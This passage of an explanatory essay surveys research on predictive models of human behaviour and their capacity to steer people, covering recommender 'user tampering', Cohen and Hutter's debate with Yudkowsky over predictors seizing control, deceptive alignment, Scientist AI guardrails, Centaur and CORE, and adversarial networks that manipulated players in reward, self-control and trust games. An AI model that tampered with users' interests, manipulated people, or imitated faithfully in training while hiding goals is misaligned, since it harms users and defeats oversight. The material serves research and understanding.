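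Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its reward over time, can make the incentive to change users' interests explicit. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trace how a recommendation changes a user's interests, the changed interests lead to different clicks, and the clicks produce reward. They call this problem *user tampering*. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting users' interests. A system *exploits* tampering if it recommends something that the same training would not have taught it to recommend had recommendations left interests unchanged. In their small simulation, a system learned to exploit tampering.

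A recommender can change users' interests without having a model of what those interests are. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, so the recommender can't tell the two students apart. It can still learn from thousands of other users that one sequence of articles leads to more clicks than another.

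A designer can try to remove the incentive to change people by making the system *myopic*, so that it counts only its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues found that some supposedly myopic systems still learned to sacrifice immediate reward for later gains. They also tried moving each model to a different group of users at every step, so that no model would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not in a simulated news feed. A system without this incentive may still change people by accident, as the bank's first model did.

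Russell's claim therefore holds for some training methods and not others. Training on a fixed log of clicks does not reward a system for making users more predictable, but training that credits a system for the later effects of its choices may. Estimating how large these effects are among real users requires evidence from deployed recommenders.

### Could a predictor acquire goals of its own?

In all the cases so far, the objective comes from a person or a training procedure. Some writers worry that a very capable predictor could also develop goals that nobody gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in 2008, in what critics now call the *attention director* argument. To predict well, a system sometimes has to decide what to attend to and what to think about next. The part that makes these decisions, the attention director, must aim for an accurate prediction. Yudkowsky reasoned that almost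 any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and that the surest way to get them is to take control of humanity first, so a sufficiently clever attention director would try to do that.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reply in defence of *imitation learners*, systems trained to predict what a human would do and then do it. They note that an accurate prediction is a short-term aim, whereas seizing power is most useful for long-term ones. Their main objection is that the attention director would have no reason to model its choices as affecting the outside world. Until now, those choices have affected only the computation that produces the prediction, and a simple model of that computation accounts for everything the attention director has observed. To find a way of taking over the world, it would need a more complicated model in which its choices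 also reach the outside world through the computer's hardware, an effect it has never observed.

Cohen and Hutter accept that a system that predicts people must already know a lot about Earth, which includes the computer it runs on, but they say this is not enough. To choose between actions, the attention director must know what would happen if it took actions that it does not in fact take. A description of Earth contains only the choices the director actually makes, so the link from other choices to their effects would still be an extra complication.

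The reply works best for a predictor that learns from a fixed archive. Cohen and Hutter assume that what happens after a prediction is irrelevant to the part of the predictor that helps make it. An outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested breaks this assumption because it selects models based on what happens after their predictions. The resulting model might nudge its users, which is far less extreme than seeking control over them, but it would no longer be a pure predictor.

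A system that predicts human planners must be able to plan, and Yudkowsky has suggested that this ability might come to pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan inside a computer does nothing until something carries it out. If the system works out which emails would get a factory built, the factory won't be built unless someone sends them. This is true, but it is little reassurance about the streaming service, because its optimiser is built to act on the forecasts.

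A third worry is *deceptive alignment*. Part of the predictor might have its own goal, imitate people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, and pursue the goal later. Cohen and Hutter object that during training such a part would only approve the output of the component that does the imitating. A component that approves everything would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the deceptive part with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how engineers build future systems.

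Their most general argument that imitators are safe is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did so would be a very bad imitation of one. One critic replied that people may have lacked the ability rather than the desire, since some would surely take absolute power if they could. The critic agrees that imitators are safe, but only because they won't have such powers, and considers this a poor guarantee of safety in the long term. An imitator of ordinary people would also copy their faults as well as their restraint.

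Cohen and Hutter discuss only human extinction, but a predictor can do a lot of damage short of that. Their argument also covers only systems that purely imitate. Developers train today's leading language models first to predict text, then with rewards for completing tasks. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider long-term planners trained for competence far more dangerous than imitators.

A predictor with no goals of its own can still produce text that serves someone else's. Evan Hubinger and colleagues discuss this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which treats language models as predictors that people steer by describing a situation. Suppose someone asks such a model for a research paper from ten years in the future. If AI systems write most papers by then, an accurate prediction will imitate an AI's writing, and if that AI has harmful goals, the text may serve them. Hubinger and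 colleagues also warn that predictions can be self-fulfilling, since people read them and act on them. They nevertheless argue that accurate prediction is probably easier to instil than most objectives because it is simple.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building powerful AI that predicts and explains but does not act, which they call *Scientist AI*. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. It would treat a human statement as evidence that someone said it, without assuming that it was true. People could use Scientist AI for research or as a guardrail on other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

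The proposal deals better with goals that arise inside a predictor than with goals that people attach to one. The streaming service's optimiser needs only a list of actions, a forecast for each and an instruction to pick the action with the highest forecast. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could ask it for the same forecasts and act on them. The group's guarantees don't cover this misuse, and companies that profit from agents have a strong reason to do it.

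The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. A perfect predictor can confirm that the third cancellation page will reduce cancellations to 4%, but it can't say whether the page will harm 800 people until someone has decided that holding unwilling subscribers is a harm and what counts as unwilling. This is a minor difficulty for murder or a deadly virus, because people agree well enough about those. The guardrail would be least reliable for quiet manipulation, where the harm is that people do something other than what they want.

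### Ngo and Christiano on measurable goals

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo have debated whether optimisation of this kind could damage a whole society. In 2019, Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which powerful systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. Human reasoning about the future would gradually lose influence to machines better at meeting such targets.

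Richard Ngo doubted that narrow systems could cause this kind of harm. To keep reported crime low while real crime rises, an AI would have to stop surveys, journalists and academics from revealing the truth, which takes general reasoning over long periods. A system trained on a few simple figures wouldn't have that ability, and one that did could probably also learn to follow vague instructions, so there would be less reason to give it a crude target. Ngo also thought that the pressure to hand power to such systems was weaker than Christiano supposed, because large technology companies have plenty of money to spare and governments can punish them.

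Christiano replied that the machines in his story understand the world well and are not narrow systems. People proceed by trial and error because they don't understand the machines and can only keep the ones that seem to work. He feared that a system trained to follow instructions might instead learn to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly, which is different when that person can be fooled. Ngo thought this possible, but expected developers to notice, because they would spend far more effort checking a finished system than scoring each training example. By the end, Ngo was more sympathetic to Christiano's argument, and much of their remaining disagreement was about how AI systems extend what they learn in training to longer tasks.

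They also disagreed about Facebook's news feed. Ngo thought it steered the future towards polarisation in a weak sense, without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast, and thought a feed that happens to polarise people wouldn't get better at it as the technology improved. He thought repeatedly testing different versions was closer to real steering, because a company that tested on more people over longer periods would move the world towards whatever it was selecting for. The same distinction applies to the bank and the five recommenders. The bank's first model changes borrowers by accident, while a company that keeps choosing the recommender with the best monthly figures has a process that can improve at changing people.

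Manipulation was one danger from narrow AI that Ngo did take seriously. It offers the conditions under which a narrow predictor works best: data about how people respond are plentiful, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough for the data to stay useful. He expected addictive AI products to become a serious public-health problem but not a catastrophe, because people would learn about the danger and protect themselves.

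### From one subscriber to a whole society

Besides accuracy, a harmful predictor needs an objective that conflicts with people's interests, a means of influencing them, enough reach and enough time. For a harm like Carla's, a rough estimate is

total harm = N × Δ × h × T,

where N is the number of people the system reaches, Δ is the change it makes in the probability of the behaviour, h is the monthly harm to each person affected, and T is the number of months. The third cancellation page reaches 10,000 people, lowers the probability of cancelling by 0.08 and costs each affected person $10 a month. If nobody escapes, the total after a year is $96,000. A service with 100 million subscribers could use the same model and the same page to hold eight million people, at a cost to them of $960 million. Knowledge of values does not appear in the formula, and accuracy matters only because it helps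 the company to find a large Δ.

A system can badly harm one person even if it is hardly used and runs only briefly. A single forecast of survival can be enough if a doctor withholds treatment because of it. Even a system that predicts nothing except survival can therefore cause severe harm. The severity depends on the decision people base on the forecast.

A predictor can harm many people only through a channel that they can't easily avoid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, discusses *performative power*, a firm's ability to use its predictions to change how a population behaves. A firm with enough of this power can steer people towards whatever is profitable. A small streaming service has little, because its customers can warn their friends and sign up elsewhere, but the only bank that lends in a town has a lot, even if its model is no better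 than anyone else's.

To damage a whole society, a system would have to affect something most people depend on, such as credit, news or elections, faster than people could respond. Narrow prediction limits this kind of harm because people can respond in ways the system doesn't predict. Subscribers who can't find the cancel button may block the payment at their bank, complain to a newspaper or vote for a politician who promises to ban such pages. A model that forecasts only cancellations can't predict any of this, and once people change their habits, forecasts based on its old data become unreliable, as Lucas would have expected. A system that could anticipate and defeat all these responses would need to predict a very wide range of human behaviour, and would probably encode a lot about what people value.

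But a narrow system rarely works alone. The streaming service also employs lawyers who know what regulators will tolerate and managers who can replace the page before a ban takes effect. They supply the general reasoning that the model lacks. The effects of several narrow systems can also accumulate. Ngo expected the effects of millions of systems with different targets to mostly cancel out. This is plausible when one shop's gain is another's loss, but less so when the systems have similar effects, as when every app on a phone is designed to keep its owner awake.

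## Tests of models that predict human choices

Dennett's argument suggests that a predictor that has to cover a wide range of human behaviour will develop something like a notion of desire. Psychologists have now built predictors broad enough to test parts of this idea. The best known is Centaur, a language model designed to predict what people will do in any psychological experiment that can be described in words (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*).

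### How Centaur works

The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had already trained on an enormous amount of text. They collected the results of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each person's session as a transcript. In one experiment, people learned which trees grow best in each of two gardens. Each transcript gives the instructions, describes each tree by its leafiness and branchiness, and records which key the person pressed and how many points they earned.

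The team trained Centaur to predict the key presses. Errors on the rest of the text didn't count, so Centaur wasn't trained to write better instructions. The team kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained a set of extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

They scored each forecast as −log p, where p is the probability the model had given to what the person actually did. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are penalised heavily. For example, if the streaming service's model gives Carla a 90% chance of staying, it scores 0.11 when she stays and 2.30 when she cancels.

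Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. Its average score was 0.44, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and a collection of 14 models, most of them built by psychologists for particular kinds of task, scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment, but they were at a disadvantage because each had to use the same settings for everyone. Psychologists usually fit such a model to one person's earlier choices and use it to predict that person's later ones, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

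### Magic carpets and a third option

Lucas warned that a model fitted to old conditions may fail under new ones. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. In one training experiment, people chose between spaceships that flew to different planets in search of treasure. One test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another test offered three options where the most similar training experiment had offered two. A third tested logic, which no training experiment had covered, using questions based on the American law-school admission test.

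| People's choices in | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments, new participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The magic-carpet version | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The three-option version | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur performed best in every comparison, and it also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. A smaller version, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, did less well on unfamiliar experiments.

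With three options, the specialised model scored barely better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. Its settings came from the two-option experiment, so its failure is a small example of Lucas's problem. It doesn't show that a psychological theory fitted to the new task would have done badly. Centaur won on the logic questions, but its score of 1.65 means that it gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%.

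### Forecasting one choice and simulating a person

A model can score well by predicting that people will repeat their last choice. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and a second pays out 20% of the time, until the odds swap without warning after fifty rounds. A model that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right in most rounds. But if the model has to play the game itself, it keeps repeating its own previous choice and never switches machines.

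When the researchers ran Centaur this way, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama had predicted less accurately, but its play was closer to what they expected. They based that expectation on a simple learning model, not on real players, so this test alone doesn't show that Centaur differs from people.

Namazova and colleagues' second test used real data from a game in which people make either one free choice or six. People with six choices experiment more at first because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted single choices about as well as a specialised model, but didn't show this pattern when it played the game on its own. Binz and colleagues had reported a better result in the same game, where Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, with a similar amount of exploration. Namazova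 and colleagues instead measured how the share of good choices changed from round to round, so a model could match people on average points and exploration but still differ from them on this measure.

The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. People sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and have to notice when the rule changes. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both forecasting and imitating people's choices. Centaur made far more errors than people did, by sticking to old rules and by losing track of current ones.

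These failures limit some kinds of steering more than others. To choose a cancellation page for Carla, the streaming service needs to forecast only her next action. To plan a month of messages in advance, it would have to forecast her fifth response from its own guesses about the first four, and its errors could accumulate. But a company can usually see what she does before it chooses the next message, so it again needs to forecast only her next action, which is where Centaur does best.

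### What happens without the instructions

Two groups of critics suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the data and made little use of the task instructions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted better than the specialised models. Centaur could perhaps have inferred the task from the rest of the transcript, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made further changes to the transcripts of the four tasks on which it did best. One version had no instructions, another contained only the sequence of keys that people had pressed, and a third included a false instruction to answer J every time, whatever else the text said.

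Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate their answers.

The success with bare key presses supports them, because it shows how much of a person's behaviour in a short experiment can be predicted from what they have just done, without any information about what the choices meant. Povinelli and Vonk's behaviour-reader predicts behaviour in much the same way.

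The false instruction is a weaker test because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, not to obey orders in the transcript. After a few rounds, the altered transcript shows someone who was told to press J every time but keeps pressing other keys as well. A good predictor should infer that this person is ignoring the instruction. The version without instructions has a similar weakness. In the garden task, the remaining text still gives the points each choice earned and the points the other would have earned, so anyone could work out the aim of the game.

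Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it did use them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that the predictions of smaller models of this type depend on what participants saw and were told. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tried Centaur on nine studies in which people had read computer code and, for example, said what it would output or rated how readable it was, which are very different from slot-machine tasks. Centaur's predictions matched people's answers better than Llama's did, depended less on a participant's earlier answers, and benefited more from information about the task. The last two results are the opposite of what we would expect from the shortcut theory.

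Centaur's developers did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the critics had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the wider programme, but had shifted the burden of proof.

The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter et al., 2026), by a group that includes three people who worked on Centaur. They accept that models like Centaur diverge from people in places, but argue that they can still be useful. They had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products, test the theories on Centaur instead of human participants, and revise them over 25 rounds. They then checked the two surviving theories against ten experiments with real people.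 The theories' average squared errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 for a classic rule that decides by the single most reliable difference between the products, and 0.161 for one that counts the points in favour of each. The best theories that the same procedure found by experimenting on people had an error of 0.018.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator only has to capture the regularities in human behaviour that separate one theory from another, not reproduce that behaviour exactly. They recommend switching to human participants when an experiment is too unlike the simulator's training data. They defend using Centaur without claiming that it understands anyone. The same reasoning applies to an optimiser. To pick the cancellation page that keeps the most subscribers, the streaming service needs a model that ranks the pages correctly, even if all its percentages are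 a little wrong.

### Behaviour without cognition

Other critics object to treating prediction as a theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They argue that a theory of human memory must rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. A model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the data. They add that Centaur's apparent generality comes from turning every experiment into text, which leaves it only the task of predicting what comes next. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) likewise describes Centaur as finishing stories about people in experiments. It argues that one can reasonably celebrate this ability while denying that it leads to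 a theory of the mind.

Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human minds and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Critics told *Science* (2025) that it recalls far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake the *ascription fallacy*, in which observers see a machine produce the same output as people and then explain the machine by the theory that explains people. In their experiments on the spaceship task, general language models without Centaur's training, given only a description of the task's structure, matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Some of the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

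Binz and colleagues have some evidence that Centaur imitates some things better than others. In one study, people predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial player in economic games, and they found the artificial player harder to predict. Centaur also predicted the artificial player less accurately, getting 35% of its moves right compared with 64% of the human moves. This shows that Centaur's training tuned its predictions to people specifically. Orr and colleagues could reply that training on the artificial player would have tuned them differently.

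Much of this dispute is about whether Centaur works like a brain, which is separate from whether it encodes what people want. An alien that reasoned differently from us could still know that Carla is fed up. But if the critics are right, Centaur predicts a broad range of human choices fairly accurately without anything they would call understanding.

The experiments are also a poor test of whether a model knows human values, because in most of them the experimenter decides what the participants should want. The gardeners want points and are told how to get them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the reward function is roughly known and nearly the same for everyone, while people differ mainly in their planners: how fast they learn, how much they explore and what they forget. A model can predict their choices in the experiment without learning what else they care about.

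### A small model built from psychological theory

In October 2026, Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's authors, published *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. It describes CORE, a model built from a few established ideas about memory. Like Centaur, CORE takes transcripts as input, but it starts with no knowledge of language or the world and is given no other text. It has 452,608 parameters, about one for every 150,000 in Centaur.

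CORE consists of six layers of memory. At each step, a layer recalls what it associates with the current input and stores only the part that it failed to expect:

stored value = input − what memory predicted.

Old associations fade at a rate that depends on the context. The rule for storing surprises comes from theories of animal learning, in which an animal that always hears a bell before food stops learning from the pairing once it expects the food.

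Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about seven million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, an enlarged collection introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). On sessions not used for fitting, CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Its average score per choice was 0.44, against 0.65 for Centaur (lower is better). The comparison probably favours CORE, because it had learned from other sessions of the same studies, some of which were published after Centaur.

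They also let CORE take part in the experiments by itself, and it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original researchers had found in people. A version with one layer instead of six reproduced only 22. CORE reproduced all 11 effects in experiments on exploration, but only 7 of 12 in experiments on language and social judgement. For example, it did not reproduce the effect of wording on people's answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. It also did not reproduce shoppers' shift towards quality and away from a low price when an inferior third product is added.

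Binz and Schulz think many of the tasks in this last group depend on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory. This fits the pattern the philosophical arguments suggested. A model with no information about human life can predict how people play slot machines very well, because their behaviour in the game contains most of the information needed. Its predictions are worse when the choice depends on what people already care about or believe.

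It remains unclear whether theory or scale improves predictions about new tasks more. Binz and Schulz tested CORE only on new sessions of experiments it had already been trained on. Centaur beat the older specialised models when their settings were carried over to a changed experiment, but one of those models, which psychologists had designed for card sorting, beat Centaur at that task, on which Centaur had not been trained. New experiments with people also supported the theories that Jagadish and colleagues found, though all of these experiments concerned the same kind of choice. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* offers a partial explanation. A model's size hardly affects how well it predicts the kinds of experiment it was trained on, but does limit how well it predicts other kinds. Unlike CORE, large language models have been trained on text that covers subjects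 such as magic carpets and law exams.

This is a reason to expect that a small model is enough for narrow prediction. The streaming service needs to predict only one kind of choice and has millions of examples of it. Researchers have used a small neural network to steer people in laboratory games, as the next section describes.

### General language models and human players

Without any special training on experiments, Llama was almost as accurate as the specialised models in familiar experiments, and far more accurate with three options. General models also did well at forecasting the survey ratings that Strimling and colleagues collected. Further training can reduce this accuracy. Developers turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant through *post-training*, which makes such models less human-like, according to the title of the paper that introduced Psych-201.

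*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and four language models play rock-paper-scissors. It used records of 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple computer programs, or bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and countered them. A player could consistently beat any of the bots by working out its pattern. The language models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each played 20 games against every bot under similar instructions.

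The strongest models won more often than people and could beat more complicated bots. To find out why, Wang and colleagues used an AI system to write short programs that predicted each player's next move, favouring accurate, readable ones. The best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same two parts. One learned which moves had worked well, and the other tracked the opponent. The program for Gemini tracked the opponent in more detail and also learned from what the moves not chosen would have earned. The researchers caution that such programs may not match the real causes of the behaviour.

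Someone who used Gemini as a stand-in for a human player would expect people to notice patterns that they miss. Similarly, a company might test a confusing cancellation page on a language model, see it find the button immediately, and conclude that customers will too.

The bots in this study also clearly show that a player can predict and exploit opponents without understanding their desires, since the bots have none. A player who discovers that a bot tends to answer rock with paper can play scissors and win. People have desires, but they also fall into patterns in this game, such as favouring rock on the first move, and an opponent can exploit such a pattern without knowing the reason for it.

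### Looking inside the predictors

Researchers can't tell what a model encodes from its forecasts alone, so some have examined models' internal states. Binz and colleagues compared these states with brain scans of 94 people making choices in variants of the spaceship task, and found that Centaur's matched the scans more closely than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without Centaur's training could also closely match brain activity. They warn that such a match may arise only because the model and the person are dealing with the same task.

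Binz and Schulz looked for familiar signs of learning inside CORE. In experiments with several separate games, they measured how strongly it updated its memory after each result. In the part of the model where the effect was clearest, these updates shrank during a game in 15 of 17 experiments, as they should when evidence accumulates. In all 17, its memory also became much shorter at the start of each new game. These patterns describe how a person learns and forgets, so they belong to the planner. Neither team searched for a pattern that represents what a participant wants, and they would have found little in games played for points.

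Accurate forecasts are uncertain evidence that a model has learned what causes the outcomes it predicts. In 2025, Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues described a model that forecast orbits accurately without having learned the law of gravity. This is possible because orbits are regular, so anyone who has seen enough of them can continue the curve without knowing what causes it. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa said we naturally assume that a machine that speaks and writes proofs as people do must have a mental model of the world like ours.

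The comparison supports the idea that a system could forecast Carla's payments without encoding her frustration. But physicists can check whether a model has learned the law of gravity because they already know the law, and there is no agreed formula for what Carla wants. Orbits are also a narrow subject, whereas a compact notion such as desire would be far more useful for a predictor that covers most of human life. One model's failure to learn a law doesn't show that larger or differently trained models would fail too.

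Showing that a predictor contains no information about values would be even harder. A model that mispredicts people's moral choices may still encode what they care about, much as the model that Villuri and colleagues probed encoded more logic than its answers showed. Researchers who find nothing may also have looked for the wrong pattern.

A more direct test would check whether a predictor of subscribers' behaviour has different internal states for people like Ana and people like Carla when both have behaved identically so far. Researchers would need records with some hint of the difference, such as visits to the help pages, and interviews to find out which subscribers wanted to leave.

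## Experiments in which behaviour models steer people

The predictors in the previous section only had to forecast what people would do. A system that steers people also has to handle how they respond to its own choices, and its forecasts may miss those responses. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried to steer 660 online workers using networks far smaller than Centaur.

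### The player, the network and the adversary

In the first experiment, a player sees two squares on a screen and repeatedly chooses one. A smiley face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, a program called the *adversary* decides which squares will pay. It is meant to make the player choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it controls only when the rewards are available.

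The team built the adversary in two stages. They first trained a *recurrent neural network*, which updates an internal state after every step, to predict people's next choices, using data from 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. They then froze the network and trained the adversary against it, because training on people would have been far too slow. The adversary earned a point whenever the network chose the target, and over hundreds of thousands of training steps it learned how to place the rewards.

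In a game with a real player, the player made the choices instead of the network. The network updated its state from those choices, and the adversary used that state to place the next rewards.

| | What it receives | What it tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network | the player's last choice and whether it paid | predict the next choice |
| Adversary | the network's internal state and forecast, the number of turns played, the rewards placed so far | get the target chosen |
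| Player | a smiley or sad face after each choice | collect smiley faces |

Neither program has information about who the player is or why they are playing. The network has presumably learned that people tend to return to a square that has just rewarded them, which is a basic fact about what they want. But it could have learned equally well from players who hated smiley faces and avoided them, and the adversary would then have used the faces to drive them away from the other square.

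The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from players with no preference. The frozen network had chosen it 76.4% of the time in simulated games. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that people chose the target less often than the network partly because the training data came from a different group of people.

### How timing hides a reward

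A reward affects a player only if they choose the square it is on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversary pays on the target at moments when the player has an 80% chance of choosing it, and on the other square at moments when the player has a 10% chance of choosing that one. On average, the player finds

25 × 0.8 = 20 rewards on the target and 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 on the other square.

The target seems far better, although the adversary has put the same number of rewards on each.

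Simulated games show how the adversary found such moments, using tactics that nobody had programmed. It usually began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the network had settled there, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when the network was choosing the target, and rewarded the target only now and then to save rewards for later. If the network strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to go straight back to the target after an unrewarded visit to the other square. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just as the player went back.

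### Provoking errors and building trust

The second game tested self-control. Players pressed the space bar when they saw a common symbol and had to hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only rearrange the symbols, and it received no information about how a particular player was doing. The network behind it had learned from 770 people. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

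People in the original data got worse at holding back as the game went on, so the adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end. It still spread many of them out, since players could probably have stayed alert through one short burst. The effect was small, at two extra errors, but the adversary achieved it without adapting to individual players.

The third was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round the player receives 20 units of money and sends some amount x to a partner. The experimenter triples it, and the partner returns some amount r. They earn

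player: 20 − x + r  partner: 3x − r.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network on data from 232 people whose partner had repaid them at random, then trained two adversaries against it. Each adversary took the partner's role and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it received. One was trained to maximise its own earnings over the ten rounds. The other lost points at the end for any difference between its total and the player's.

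Both adversaries succeeded. The selfish adversary, which played 209 people, earned significantly more than either the random partner or the fair adversary. The fair adversary, which played 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap between its earnings and the human player's than the other two did.

Their strategies had more in common than their aims suggest. The selfish adversary began with large repayments, returning up to 75% to people who had sent very little, then cut them sharply and gave nothing back in the last round. The fair adversary needed trust as well. Setting the two earnings equal gives

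r = 2x − 10,

so if a player sends 10 units, the partner should return 10 of the 30 it receives, and both end the round with 20. If the player sends less than 5, the formula asks for a negative repayment, which means that no repayment can make the round fair. The fair adversary therefore also repaid cautious players generously in the early rounds to persuade them to send more. Someone who started cautiously would have met with generosity from either.

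One adversary was greedy and the other fair because the researchers scored them differently, not because of anything in the network. Similarly, the streaming service's system would pick another cancellation page if the company changed the optimiser's objective. The network was also extremely small, with three units, compared with eight in the self-control game and ten in the game with two squares, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

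### Adversaries trained on the wrong learner

An adversary might succeed with a few general tricks that work on anyone. Dezfouli and colleagues have evidence against this. They had also trained an adversary on 1,000 simulated players who followed *Q-learning*, a standard model of learning from reward. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of what each square pays and corrects it after each choice:

new Q = Q + α(reward − Q),

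where α sets how fast it learns. It then tends to choose the square with the higher estimate. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, with different tactics from those that worked on people. It paid on the target only a few times in the first half and left most of the other square's rewards until late in the game.

The researchers then tested each adversary against the other's opponent. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners managed 58.1% against the network that imitated people. Both tests were simulations, so they don't show how real people would have responded to the adversary trained on Q-learners. But the results suggest that each adversary exploited the habits of one kind of learner. Steering depends heavily on an accurate model of behaviour, even when it needs hardly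 any information about values.

While the adversary trains, the network also has to play whole games by itself. A model that predicts people's choices well can be bad at this. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur sometimes stuck with a slot machine after it had stopped being the better one. An adversary trained against Centaur might learn that it can stop rewarding players once they settle on the target, and then lose real players who notice and switch.

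### The Choice Engineering Competition

The game with two squares came from a contest to compare two ways of influencing people, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A *choice architect* relies on general psychological principles, such as that first impressions last, while a *choice engineer* uses a mathematical model that predicts how likely each choice is. In one of the paper's examples, a professor knows which guest lecturers are the most interesting and must schedule them so that students keep coming all year. An architect might put the best ones first, while an engineer would calculate attendance under different timetables.

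Entrants had to bias people towards one of two options over 100 choices, again with exactly 25 rewards on each. In the *static* track, they fixed all the rewards in advance, which can be done in about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways. In the *dynamic* track, they submitted a program that could respond to each player's choices.

Dan and Loewenstein's own simulations showed that a reward schedule optimised for the wrong model of choice can do worse than a simple one. A simple schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learners achieved 64%, and a dynamic one 70%. But a static schedule optimised for a different model, called CATIE, achieved only 53%.

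The contest tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Two 2025 papers drew different lessons from the results. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which Dan and Loewenstein wrote with Ori Plonsky, concludes that engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule relied on CATIE, a model Plonsky had designed with Ido Erev. CATIE ("contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration") combines several tendencies in how people choose. The university reports that this schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

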